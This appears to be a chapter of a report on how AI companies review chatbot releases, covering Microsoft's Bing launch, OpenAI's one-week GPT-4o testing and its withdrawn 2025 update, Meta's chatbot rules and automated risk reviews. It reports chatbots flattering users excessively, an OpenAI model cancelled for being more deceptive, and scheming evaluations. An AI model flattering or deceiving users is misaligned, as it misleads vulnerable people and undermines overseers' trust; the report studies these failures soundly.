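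Microsoft released the chatbot on 7 February 2023 to people on a waiting list, some of whom soon reported disturbing conversations. In *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the first week, Microsoft explained that sessions of 15 or more questions could confuse the model or draw it into a tone the company had not intended. It argued that building a product like this "can't be done solely in the lab".

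About ten days after the launch, Microsoft limited users to 5 exchanges per session and 50 per day, as announced in another *The new Bing & Edge* post. It soon raised the limits to 6 and 60. By 25 March they were 20 and 200, according to Pureinfotech's *Microsoft ups Bing AI chats per session and day limits* (2023).

The quick correction supports Microsoft's case for learning from a limited release. But Microsoft could have launched with the five-turn limit already in place. Its own data indicated that the vast majority of users found their answers within five exchanges, so the limit would have inconvenienced few of them. A reviewer with the power to impose conditions could have asked for it without delaying the product. It is less certain that a reviewer would have thought of it, although a user in India had complained about the chatbot months earlier.

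### Microsoft's ethics and society team

Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI wrote rules, and a separate ethics and society team helped designers apply them. The team had about 30 members in 2020. In October 2022, Microsoft moved most of them elsewhere and left about seven, according to Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*.

John Montgomery, a corporate vice president, explained the change in a recorded meeting. He told the team that pressure from Nadella and Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, was "very very high" to get OpenAI's models to customers very quickly. When an employee asked him to reconsider, he answered, "I don't think I will," saying the pressures remained the same. He also said the team was "evolving", with more of its work moving into product teams. On 6 March 2023, Montgomery called the remaining members to an online meeting, where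 they learned that Microsoft was eliminating the team.

Microsoft made the first cut weeks before ChatGPT's launch, so ChatGPT can't have caused it. Google was reacting to ChatGPT's success, but Microsoft was already hurrying to use OpenAI's models before that success was visible.

The team doesn't seem to have ever had a veto. In a 2022 memo, it warned that Bing Image Creator, a tool that made pictures from text, could imitate living artists so closely that people could hardly tell the copies from the originals. Its main proposals were to block prompts that named living artists and to create a marketplace for artists' work. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft launched the tool in test countries without adopting either. Microsoft said it had modified the tool before launch in response to the memo.

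Closing the team therefore removed a source of evidence and objections. Microsoft replied that its overall investment in responsible AI was growing. Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Ramping Up Its 'Responsible AI Program'* (2023) reported that Crampton wrote in May 2023 that nearly 350 people worked on responsible AI, 129 of them full time. She argued that a single team could not have met the company's objectives, according to Digital Trends' *Microsoft has a new way to keep ChatGPT ethical*.

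Those numbers make the loss of seven people look minor, and specialists inside product teams can catch problems early. But a specialist who reports to the product's manager is in a weak position to argue against launching it. Microsoft (2023) partly addressed this in July, when it promised that for high-risk systems it would choose red teamers, the people who attack a product to find its flaws, from outside the product team. The pledge gave the company more independent evidence but did not give those testers the power to stop a release.

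### Less time, a higher bar and fewer reviewers

Accounts of the race often merge three different changes. A company can give reviewers less time, demand stronger grounds before it blocks a product, or employ fewer reviewers. The earlier example of three independent reviewers with vetoes can show how the effects of these changes differ. Only the rates for hurried reviewers are new, and like the earlier rates, they are assumptions.

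| Change | Each reviewer passes | Unsafe models released | Safe models released |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% of unsafe, 90% of safe | 2.7% | 72.9% |
| Less time | 40% of unsafe, 85% of safe | 6.4% | 61.4% |
| Higher bar for blocking | 50% of unsafe, 97% of safe | 12.5% | 91.3% |
| One reviewer instead of three | 30% of unsafe, 90% of safe | 30% | 90% |

Hurried reviewers block more safe products and approve more unsafe ones, so the company gets faster but worse decisions. Raising the bar for blocking a release lets more products through, both safe and unsafe, which can be sensible if delay now does the company more harm. Three lenient reviewers still do better than one stricter one, so a company that thinks its reviewers are too strict may do better to relax their standard than to remove reviewers.

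Google's Green Lane shortened reviews, and the lower fairness score made it harder to block a release. Google's responsible AI staff also shrank slightly, losing at least three people in the January layoffs, including the head of governance and programs. Letting development teams review their own work would reduce the number of independent reviewers even if nobody left.

The loss of reviewers is clearest at Microsoft. The evidence that this loss shortened testing is weaker, since Microsoft's staff had worked with GPT-4 for about five months before Bing's launch. Sam Schillace, a Microsoft executive, wrote in an internal email in March 2023 that it was an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about "things that can be fixed later".

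Schillace's rule works for some harms. Microsoft could fix an erratic chatbot by shortening conversations, but an update can't help a diver who has already followed a chatbot's bad advice. A company that uses the rule therefore needs time before launch for reviewers to work out which problems can be fixed later.

How a company lowers its standards also matters. In 2022, after reviewers warned about deepfakes, Google stopped its image generators from depicting people, even in internal tests. Internal users complained, partly because rivals' models had no such limit. Researchers then generated 20,000 synthetic faces, checked that existing software could recognise them, and allowed pictures of people without photorealistic faces. Google had relaxed the rule under competitive pressure, but only after testing a safeguard that could replace part of it. It still kept Imagen, one of the generators,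 from the public because of its stereotypes.

### Whether the harms support the reviewers or the executives

Gennai's team of reviewers had documented that chatbots could give false information, and Bard went on to do so. Google's accuracy problems continued in 2024, when its AI search answers advised people to eat rocks and put glue on pizza, according to a New York Times article in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

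The executives have a better case on severity. Reports from the time describe wrong answers and unsettling conversations rather than injuries, and both companies launched with guardrails and restricted access. But false answers do most of their harm when someone believes one and never reports it. Because the launches were limited, the results also can't show what would have happened if Google had ignored its reviewers entirely.

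The claim that a few weeks' delay would be disastrous has held up worst. Schillace wrote that the first company to introduce a product wins in the long term, and that the difference is sometimes "measured in weeks". Google released Bard six weeks after Bing's chatbot and embarrassed itself again a year later. By May 2026, The New York Times found a growing consensus in Silicon Valley that Google had caught up and could win the AI race. Google's early hurry may have helped it recover, but since it recovered from these setbacks, it could probably also have survived spending another month on Bard.

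### The two companies' reviews in 2026

Google has revised its AI Principles but still reviews products under them. Its *Responsible AI Progress Report*, published in February 2026, describes several layers of oversight across a model's life, according to Digital Watch's *Google outlines progress in responsible AI development*. In the passage of the principles that ConductAtlas reproduces, Google promises testing before and after launch but doesn't identify anyone who can refuse a launch. For the most dangerous capabilities, Google DeepMind's separate framework gives the decision to a governance body.

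Microsoft also still has its Office of Responsible AI, and Microsoft's *Responsible AI* names Mike Jackson as head of AI governance, enablement and legal. Under the company's 2025 framework for its most capable models, executive officers or their delegates make the final deployment decision.

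## GPT-4o: a one-week test in 2024 and a withdrawn update in 2025

OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a model that handles text, images and sound, on 13 May 2024. By then the company had a more formal safety gate than Google or Microsoft had used for their chatbots. GPT-4o was the first big trial of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which was five months old. The gate was in place but worked badly both for this launch and for an April 2025 update to the model, which had become ChatGPT's default. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because it flattered users too heavily.

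### A launch date before the test results

OpenAI's leaders chose a May 2024 launch date for GPT-4o, and the safety staff had to fit the tests in before it. The Washington Post reported in July 2024, in an article that the Sun Journal republished, that testers did the catastrophic-risk evaluations in a single week. Three people told the newspaper that some members of the safety team felt pressured to rush, and one of the three said, "We basically failed at the process." The company had invited staff to a launch party before testing began.

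Many staff expected GPT-4o to pass the tests but were dismayed that the company treated its new protocol as an afterthought. Jan Leike, who co-led a team working on risks from far more advanced AI, resigned days after the launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". William Saunders, a research engineer who had left in February, described a pattern of rushing safety work to meet shipping dates, so the problem may have predated GPT-4o.

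OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. It had held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work. A representative of the preparedness team, which ran the tests, said that a week was enough to complete them but that the timing had been "squeezed". The representative said the team's view afterwards was "Let's not do it again."

The team had prepared for the short testing period. In April the representative raised the problem with company leaders, including Mira Murati, and they agreed that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would instead launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. A few weeks before the launch, staff began dry runs so that they could start testing as soon as the final model arrived. They booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars.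 They also warned the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), which could only recommend changes, that it would have little time to study the results.

### How a deadline raises the cost of refusing

In the earlier calculation, with the harm *H* at 100 and the cost of delay *C* at 1, a company without rivals blocks any model with more than a 1% chance of causing serious harm. Suppose that choosing a date, telling staff and preparing a public event raise *C* to 3. The company then blocks only models with more than a 3% chance. A reviewer who puts the chance at 2% could have justified a refusal before the company chose the date but not afterwards, although the model is just as dangerous.

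The fallback plan had the opposite effect. OpenAI could keep its launch date even if the final version failed, and would lose only the improvements made since the earlier version. If that loss were 0.3 and the earlier version were safe, a reviewer could justify refusing the final version at any risk above 0.3%. The safety team also didn't have to argue for a delay during launch week, because leaders had already agreed to the fallback.

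But a fallback only helps if reviewers find the problem in time. Some tests, such as laboratory studies, take longer than a week, and the SAG could easily miss an ambiguous result if it had only a day or two to read the scores. Also, the agreed trigger for the fallback was an alarming finding, and a tester who suspected a problem but had no time to investigate it would not have had one to report.

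### What the tests found and what the lawsuits allege

The published results support the staff who expected GPT-4o to pass. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, published on 8 August 2024, reports that the model solved 19% of high-school hacking challenges and 1% of professional ones. It failed all 100 trials of tasks that involved copying itself and acquiring resources. The SAG recommended rating it Low in three of four risk categories and borderline Medium in the fourth, persuasion, because its political messages had beaten human-written ones in three of twelve comparisons. Medium is one level below High, the rating that would have blocked release.

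Two outside groups, METR and Apollo Research, also tested GPT-4o, but only after its text version was public. Across 86 tasks, METR saw no significant increase over GPT-4 in the abilities it tested. Apollo thought GPT-4o was unlikely to be capable of catastrophic scheming. If either group had found a serious danger, OpenAI would have had to withdraw a product that people were already using.

The system card also shows that the one-week test was only part of the testing. OpenAI ran risk evaluations throughout training and did a "final sweep" before launch. More than 100 external testers tried to provoke harmful behaviour between early March and late June, though the last part of their work took place after the launch and covered the voice mode.

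Families who blame ChatGPT for deaths and other harms have since made the week of testing central to their lawsuits. The parents of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in April 2025, sued that August. They allege that Sam Altman brought the release forward to compete with Google and that this "made proper safety testing impossible", the Los Angeles Times (2025) reported. Daily Citizen's *AI Company Rushed Safety Testing, Contributed to Teen’s Death, Parents Allege* reports their allegation that OpenAI had planned to release the model in late 2024, and that Altman changed the date to 13 May after learning that Google would present a new version of Gemini on 14 May. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, told Time that the company did a week of testing instead of months.

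Two June 2026 complaints, Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) and *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), go further and allege that Altman "personally overruled his safety team". The Post's reporting supports the short test and the fixed date, but it doesn't describe an override, and no public account seems to identify anybody who refused to release GPT-4o. The complaints quote the remark about the launch party, but it first appeared in the Post, so they don't independently confirm it. The safety staff may have negotiated a fallback because they thought a refusal would fail, but that is a guess.

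The risk that later mattered most for GPT-4o, that users would form a bond with it, was outside the four categories. In early testing, OpenAI had noticed people writing to the model as if they had formed such a bond, with messages such as "This is our last day together." The system card called these cases apparently benign and recommended studying the effects over longer periods.

### The update called HH

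*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. By April 2025, they report, the share of users who came back each day or week had become an important measure at OpenAI. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing an update to GPT-4o. Engineers built many candidate versions and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. They then ran A/B tests, which give some users a new version and compare their reactions with everyone else's. Users preferred the answers of the winning version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily.

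HH had learned to flatter partly from users' ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains a model by scoring its responses and making high-scoring ones more likely. The April update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In OpenAI's early assessment, this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the influence of the main score, which had limited sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement).

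Before the launch, OpenAI had the following evidence.

| Check | Result for HH | Part in the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Safety evaluations | Among the best of the candidates | Could block a launch, but mostly covered harm by malicious users |
| Offline tests of skills and behaviour | Generally good | Favoured launch |
| A/B tests | Users liked it and came back more | Favoured launch, and prevailed |
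| Hands-on testing by experts | Some said it "felt" slightly off | OpenAI considered their doubts and launched anyway |
| Test for sycophancy | OpenAI had none in its launch process | None |

OpenAI had tests for some other behaviour problems, such as hallucination and deception, but used them more to track progress than to block launches. It had reasons to test for sycophancy. Its own guidelines for model behaviour discouraged it, a researcher had described the risk in 2021, and Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022.

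The two accounts of the experts' warning differ. OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing and that some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a more specific complaint from Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. A member said the team found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to praise the user in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss the problem. If they are right, the reviewers had identified the flaw before launch and lacked only a measurement of it.

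OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained about the chatbot's flattery, and one shared a response praising the potential of a "soggy cereal cafe". By Sunday the company had decided to withdraw the update. It changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the flattery and began a full rollback on Monday 28 April, which took about a day.

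OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and did not mention the testers. Willison (2025), a software developer, called it "relatively thin" and welcomed the longer account of 2 May. That account shows that the company had weighed its experts' doubts and released the update anyway. OpenAI described this decision as "the wrong call" but did not name the person who made it.

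### Why the measurements outweighed the experts

OpenAI's mistake with the 2025 update was in how it weighed its evidence. The company had no public deadline to meet, because it expected the update to be subtle and hadn't planned to announce it. Another week of testing would therefore have been far less disruptive than postponing GPT-4o's original launch.

A positive A/B test should reassure a company only if the suspected flaw would have made the result worse. In an example with invented rates, one update in ten has a serious behaviour problem, and experts feel uneasy about 60% of the bad updates and 15% of the good ones. Their unease about an update raises the chance of a problem from 10% to about 31%. If users in an A/B test like 90% of good updates but only 30% of bad ones, a favourable result lowers that chance to 13%, and launching may be reasonable. But if the suspected problem is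 flattery, which people tend to enjoy, users might like 95% of the bad updates, and the same result would leave the chance at 32%.

The A/B test of HH was especially weak in this respect because it relied partly on user approval, which OpenAI had trained the model to earn. The Model Behavior team's hands-on testing provided evidence that was more independent of the training.

The test also measured averages, which can hide rare harms. After releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users, about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A trial with 10,000 users would include about seven such people. An update could double that number and still raise the average rating.

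There was also reason to be wary of counting every extra visit as a success. In autumn 2024, OpenAI and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. Those who used the chatbot most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, though heavy use may not have been the cause, since lonely people may talk to chatbots more.

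The formal framework for catastrophic risks would not have caught the problem either. OpenAI's revised version, published the same month, no longer tracked persuasion as a category. Keeping the category would probably have made little difference, because the 2024 persuasion tests had measured changes in political opinion.

### The rollback restored another flattering version

OpenAI told users that they were back on a version with more balanced behaviour. That version, GG, dated from late March. Altman had said publicly that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included GG. The company didn't go back further because it didn't want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

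A rollback can only be as safe as the version it restores. Vocal users mocked the absurd flattery of HH, the 2025 update, and OpenAI withdrew it after a few days. GG, the version OpenAI restored, attracted fewer complaints and remained the default until GPT-5 replaced it in August. The people at greatest risk from a flattering chatbot may be the least likely to report it, because they believe what it tells them, and OpenAI wasn't yet searching conversations for signs of distress.

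The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. HH, the withdrawn update, was available too briefly to explain many of these cases. They are better evidence of OpenAI overlooking a whole type of harm than of harm caused by one bad update.

### What OpenAI promised to change

In its May account, OpenAI said it would:

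- approve a model's behaviour explicitly before each launch, and treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block it
- block launches on the basis of indirect measurements or testers' judgement, even if A/B tests looked good
- add sycophancy tests to the launch process and improve its other offline and A/B tests
- give hands-on testing more weight in final decisions
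- sometimes let volunteers try a model in an "alpha" phase before launch
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

The commitment to block launches on testers' judgement addresses the April mistake most directly. It changes which evidence can stop a launch, but it gives nobody a new veto. If Model Behavior objected again, the people who overrode it in April could still decide that its doubts weren't strong enough. A firmer rule would have required a launch to wait until the testers who objected were satisfied or a named executive recorded a reason for going ahead.

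### Evidence on whether the promises held

OpenAI seems to have kept its promise to measure sycophancy. Wizwand's benchmark page *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set* lists scores of 14.5 for GPT-4o and 5.2 and 4 for two GPT-5 models, where lower means less sycophancy. Psychiatrists at Stanford and the nonprofit Common Sense Media also found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

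By September 2026, OpenAI was testing for those patterns. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes simulated users who hold extended conversations about mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance. The simulated users respond to the model's output, so the tests can reveal problems that a single question wouldn't. Astra did better than its predecessor in all three areas.

OpenAI has also documented some smaller updates more fully since April 2025, when it hardly told users what was changing. In August 2026 it published a safety document for an update to GPT-5.6 in ChatGPT, with mental health tests and, for the first time, a dedicated set of tests for users under 18. OpenAI ran the models at their lowest reasoning settings for the safety tests because most people use ChatGPT that way.

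Behaviour problems can now contribute to stopping a launch. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that when OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, the company's head of safety systems said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two behaviour tests. But those were measured results, and it is harder for OpenAI to keep its promise to act on a tester's doubts when the measurements look good.

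The closest known case is a sexually explicit "adult mode" for ChatGPT, which OpenAI shelved indefinitely in March 2026. Newser's *OpenAI Drops Plan to Release Erotic Chatbot*, summarising the Financial Times, reports that the company wanted long-term research first because there was little hard data on how such conversations affect people. In April 2025, by contrast, the lack of a measurement had counted in favour of launching. However, investors as well as employees had raised concerns about minors and emotional dependence, and a company has more reason to listen to investors than to a team that checks a chatbot's tone.

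The commercial pressure behind the April decision also returned quickly. In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. The memo linked to his message set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. This doesn't break any of the promises, but it puts future reviewers under the same pressure that Model Behavior faced.

It is harder to tell whether OpenAI kept its 2024 promise to allow more time for testing. Eight state attorneys general sued the company in October 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states accuse it of hurrying from one release to the next with insufficient safety testing and of using sycophancy to increase engagement. Florida had sued over similar concerns in June, so courts in nine states may consider many of the same claims. The accusations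 don't establish that testing is still too short. Internal schedules and test records, if the cases produce them, could show how long reviewers had before later launches and whether anyone stopped a launch only because the model felt wrong.

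## Meta's chatbot rules and its automated risk reviews

OpenAI's testers had doubts about the 2025 update that flattered users, but they couldn't stop it. At Meta, several departments reviewed the company's chatbot rules, and all of them approved rules that the company later disowned. Requiring more approvals therefore doesn't necessarily make a company more cautious.

### What the departments approved

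In August 2025, Reuters revealed an internal Meta document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards" (reported in Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*). The document, more than 200 pages long, set out which chatbot behaviour staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training Meta's AI products. The standards allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual" and to compliment a child's attractiveness, but prohibited describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable.

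The rules were also permissive on subjects other than children. They banned hate speech but allowed a chatbot to argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people. A chatbot could also write a false story about a living British royal having a sexually transmitted infection if it added a disclaimer.

According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the standards, and so had its chief ethicist.

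Meta removed the passages on children after Reuters asked about them. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, called them "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies". He said Meta already prohibited such conversations with minors but had enforced the ban inconsistently. Meta did not revise other passages that Reuters had flagged, and it declined to share the updated document.

Meta had received warnings months earlier. The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that Meta's chatbots engaged in sexual role-play with users of all ages. In May, 28 state attorneys general wrote to the company about the danger to children, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Demands Meta Halt AI Role-Playing Feature* (2025). The passages were still in the standards in August.

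### Why several signatures added little

The public accounts don't explain what each department checked or whether any one could have blocked the standards alone. If each did have a veto, there are two likely reasons the vetoes didn't produce caution.

Departments that share an aim, such as making a chatbot that people enjoy and that refuses few requests, will accept much the same rules, so the second and third signatures add nothing to the first. This is called absorption. Under Meta's standards, acceptable outputs also weren't necessarily "ideal or even preferable", so a department could sign without thinking the behaviour was a good idea.

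The other reason is that each department may have judged only its own concern. A lawyer asks whether an answer could lose the company a lawsuit, a policy specialist asks whether it will anger politicians, and an engineer asks whether staff can train a model to follow the rule. The passage on the British royal seems to address the legal concern. A disclaimer may reduce the legal risk of a false story, but it does little to justify having a chatbot write one.

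Dividing the work like this weakens the protection from having several vetoes. Suppose four reviewers each miss 30% of the rules that are harmful in their area and wrongly block 10% of the rules that are harmless in it.

| What the reviewers look for | Harmful rules approved |
|---|---|
| Each looks for every kind of harm | 0.8% |
| Each looks for one kind, and the harm is in one reviewer's field | 21.9% |
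| Each looks for one kind, and the harm is in nobody's field | 65.6% |

In the last case, the reviewers approve harmful rules exactly as often as harmless ones. They block about a third of harmless rules in all three cases, so the company bears the full inconvenience of four vetoes but gets much less safety from them. Reviewers who look at different evidence can catch each other's mistakes, as earlier examples showed, but only if they are all answering the same question.

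A chief ethicist's job presumably includes judging whether a chatbot should have romantic conversations with children, so specialisation can't fully explain why the passages were approved. The ethicist may have agreed with them, missed them among 200 pages, or thought an objection would fail. If the passages were a mistake, as Meta maintains, every department that approved the document missed it.

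### From a reviewer's approval to a questionnaire

Meta had a stronger safety gate for changes to its apps. *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (Allyn and Bond, 2025), an NPR report, describes internal documents about the company's privacy and integrity reviews ("integrity" covers matters such as violent content and falsehoods). For years, people conducted almost all of these reviews, and a product team could not send an update to billions of users until the risk assessors approved it. The assessors therefore had a veto in practice, although someone senior could overrule them.

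Current and former Meta employees told NPR that a 2012 agreement with the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency, required the company to review its products for privacy.

Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments, and the change was under way in April and May 2025. Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire about its project and usually gets an "instant decision" from an AI system. The decision lists the risks and what the team must do about them. The team itself checks that it has met those requirements before launching.

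People still review some projects, including those that involve new risks or on which the team wants more feedback. But human review is no longer the default, and the product team, which has the most to gain from avoiding a review, decides when to ask for one. OpenAI had a similar problem in 2023, when Altman reportedly told Murati that GPT-4 Turbo could skip the safety board.

Meta argues that people don't need to make "low-risk decisions" and says it still uses human expertise for "novel and complex issues". It also audits its automated systems' decisions. Katie Harbath, a former public policy employee at Facebook, told NPR that automation could cut duplicated work and that a company wanting both speed and quality would need more AI, with human checks.

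The argument is sound if Meta can sort its projects reliably. Suppose 30 of 1,000 projects have a serious problem and human reviewers catch 70% of them, missing 9. If people review only 100 projects, they have ten times as long for each and might catch 90% of the problems in those projects, while the automated system catches 30% of the problems in the rest. If product teams send 25 of the 30 bad projects to people, the company misses 6. If they send only 15, it misses 12. With these invented rates, the new process is an improvement only if teams send more than 20 of the 30 bad projects to a person.

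There is reason to doubt that teams would manage this. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told Allyn and Bond that most product managers and engineers aren't privacy experts, and that the company judges them on how quickly they launch products and not primarily on privacy. He added that some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". A questionnaire also can't capture a risk that the team hasn't thought of, which is most likely with new kinds of product.

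The documents also cast doubt on the description "low-risk", because Meta was considering automated reviews for AI safety and for risks to young people, the two subjects on which its chatbot standards went wrong. Many updates in those areas are surely trivial, but somebody has to tell them apart from the serious ones.

Meta's audits could supply the missing numbers if they measured how many bad projects the automated system approved. If the audits took place after launch, they would protect users less than the old reviews did, because the default by then is to keep a product on the market.

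Users in the European Union may have kept more protection. According to an internal announcement, Meta's headquarters in Ireland would continue to make decisions about products and data for the EU. European law requires large platforms to police harmful content more strictly, so Meta has a reason to retain human judgement in Europe that mostly doesn't apply elsewhere.

### What the court documents show about Zuckerberg

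New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta over sexual material and propositions that children received on Facebook and Instagram. In January 2026 the court made public internal Meta messages about AI companions, which are chatbots designed to act as a friend or partner. Meta had released the companions in early 2024. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) describes the main messages.

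| Date | Document | Content |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | Message by Ravi Sinha, head of child safety policy | Letting adults create romantic characters under 18 was not "advisable or defensible" |
| February 2024 | Message by an unnamed employee | Zuckerberg wanted to block explicit conversations with at least younger teens, and adults' romances with under-18 characters |
| 20 February 2024 | Summary of a meeting | Zuckerberg wanted rules "less restrictive than proposed" and racier conversations for adults |
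| March 2024 | Messages between two employees | Zuckerberg had rejected parental controls; staff were working on romance chatbots that minors could use |

Zuckerberg wrote none of the documents that the filing cites. New Mexico infers from them that Meta, "driven by Zuckerberg", rejected its integrity staff's recommendations and declined to impose reasonable safeguards. Stone accused the state of cherry-picking and said that even the documents it chose showed Zuckerberg ordering limits on explicit chatbots.

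The evidence partly supports each side. Zuckerberg seems to have agreed with the safety staff that adults' romances with under-18 characters should be blocked. Antigone Davis, Meta's global head of safety, had wanted to block them because they sexualise minors. The phrase "at least younger teens" doesn't make clear what Zuckerberg wanted for older teens, and the meeting summary shows only that he found some proposal too strict.

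The evidence of an override is strongest on parental controls. One employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard" for controls that would let parents turn the chatbots off, but that the leaders of Meta's generative AI group had resisted, "stating Mark decision". The employee was reporting what those leaders said about Zuckerberg, and the leaders could have exaggerated his position to win the argument. Either way, the safety staff had no veto, since citing Zuckerberg was enough to settle the matter. For a reviewer who can't check such a claim with the chief executive, the effect is the same as being overruled by him personally.

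Being senior doesn't seem to have helped objectors much. Nick Clegg, then head of global policy, wrote that he thought the approach was unwise. He worried that sexual interactions could become teenagers' main use of the companions and asked whether Meta wanted its products to be known for that. He also predicted a backlash, which came in 2025. Public policy was one of the departments that approved the chatbot standards, but given Clegg's objections, its approval is poor evidence that everyone there was content with them.

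In January 2026, Meta removed teenagers' access to AI companions until it had built a new version. IBTimes UK's *Meta's Romance AI Companions Can Talk to Minors About Sex* reports that this version was to include parental controls, which safety staff had asked for about two years earlier.

New Mexico later won a jury trial, according to Bloomberg Law's *New Mexico AG Slams Meta's Threat to Exit Over Age Verification* (2026). The jury found that Meta had violated consumer protection law, but that finding doesn't establish who rejected parental controls.

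### An internal veto under a controlling shareholder

A chief executive who overrules a safety team normally faces some risk of being dismissed by the board. OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in 2023, though he soon returned. Meta's directors are much less able to dismiss Zuckerberg because he controls a majority of the shareholder votes.

Zuckerberg's control of Meta limits what any internal veto there can achieve. He could give the head of child safety the formal right to stop a launch, and that person might use it often against product managers. But the veto would bind Zuckerberg only as long as he wanted it to, since he could withdraw it or replace that person, and no one inside the company could overrule him. Meta's framework for its most capable models doesn't solve this problem, because it leaves release decisions to a leadership team.

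Voting control could also favour caution. A chief executive who answers to impatient shareholders may fear losing the job over an expensive delay, but Zuckerberg doesn't need to. If he wanted to hold back a profitable chatbot for a year, nobody could easily stop him. Meta's caution therefore depends unusually heavily on his preferences, so a change in them matters more than adding another required approval.

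The remaining constraints are outside the company. Staff can resign, users can leave, and courts can issue orders that shareholders can't vote away.

### Whether the 2026 settlement checks launches

In August 2026, Meta settled with more than 50 state and territorial attorneys general. They had accused it of designing Instagram and Facebook to encourage compulsive use by young people and of misleading the public about the risks. The settlement ended a trial in Oakland before Zuckerberg testified (Jackson, 2026, *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*). Meta admitted no wrongdoing. A federal judge approved the deal the day the parties announced it, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

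The settlement doesn't give anyone outside Meta a veto over its launches. Its main outside check is an independent auditor, whom Meta and a committee of up to six attorneys general's offices must choose together. According to Bansal and Hendrix (2026), in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, the auditor can question staff, examine systems and data, read internal documents and take concerns directly to the states. If the auditor finds a material weakness, Meta has to write a plan to correct it. The auditor's recommendations are otherwise "non-binding".

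That gives the auditor better access to information than many internal reviewers have, and Meta can't appoint the auditor alone. But the auditor's job is to check whether Meta is carrying out the settlement, for five years according to Fortune (2026). A new product that breaks none of the terms doesn't need the auditor's consent. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states would apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential, so parents are unlikely to see the data.

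The fixed rules in the settlement constrain Zuckerberg more than the auditor does, because he can't reverse them on his own. In 2023, Law360 reported the states' allegation that he had personally rejected a ban on image filters found to harm users' mental health. Meta must now prevent users under 18 from using filters that imitate cosmetic procedures. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) also lists a default limit of two hours a day for minors and a block between midnight and 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift either one.

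However, California's summary lists no rules for chatbots. The states filed their case in 2023, before Meta released its AI companions, and aimed it at features of Facebook and Instagram. A reviewer with a veto would be most valuable for products nobody has thought of yet, because rules written for known harms are of little use against them.

Some of the terms apply only if TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept comparable obligations. Meta would then owe roughly $5 billion more, for a total of up to about $17 billion, and the daily limit for minors would fall to one hour. Meta argues in *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) that teenagers restricted on one app move to another. The conditional limits partly address the earlier problem of two companies that each hold back only if the other does.

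New Mexico, which did not join the settlement, had asked for a stronger outside check in its own case. In April 2026 it requested a court-appointed child safety monitor, paid for by Meta, who could investigate the company's systems and publish regular reports (Fortune, 2026). Meta objected that the state's proposals would infringe parental rights and stifle free expression. The proposed monitor could have taken confidential reports from employees, such as a safety specialist who was told that something was a "Mark decision", but would not have had a veto over launches either.

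## Safety teams and advisory boards that had no veto

Under Meta's 2026 settlement, an auditor will be able to investigate and advise the company but not stop a launch. Most of the safety bodies that AI companies have dissolved or overruled similarly lacked the power to block a release, so closing a safety team has rarely removed a veto.

OpenAI dissolved three safety teams between May 2024 and February 2026, and in August 2026 it denied dissolving a fourth. One of the four was named after artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

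| Team | Task | Link to release decisions | Where its work went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment, 2023 to May 2024 | Learning to control AI far more capable than people | None known | Other research groups |
| AGI Readiness, until October 2024 | Advising on whether OpenAI and the world were ready for AGI | None known beyond general advice | Other teams |
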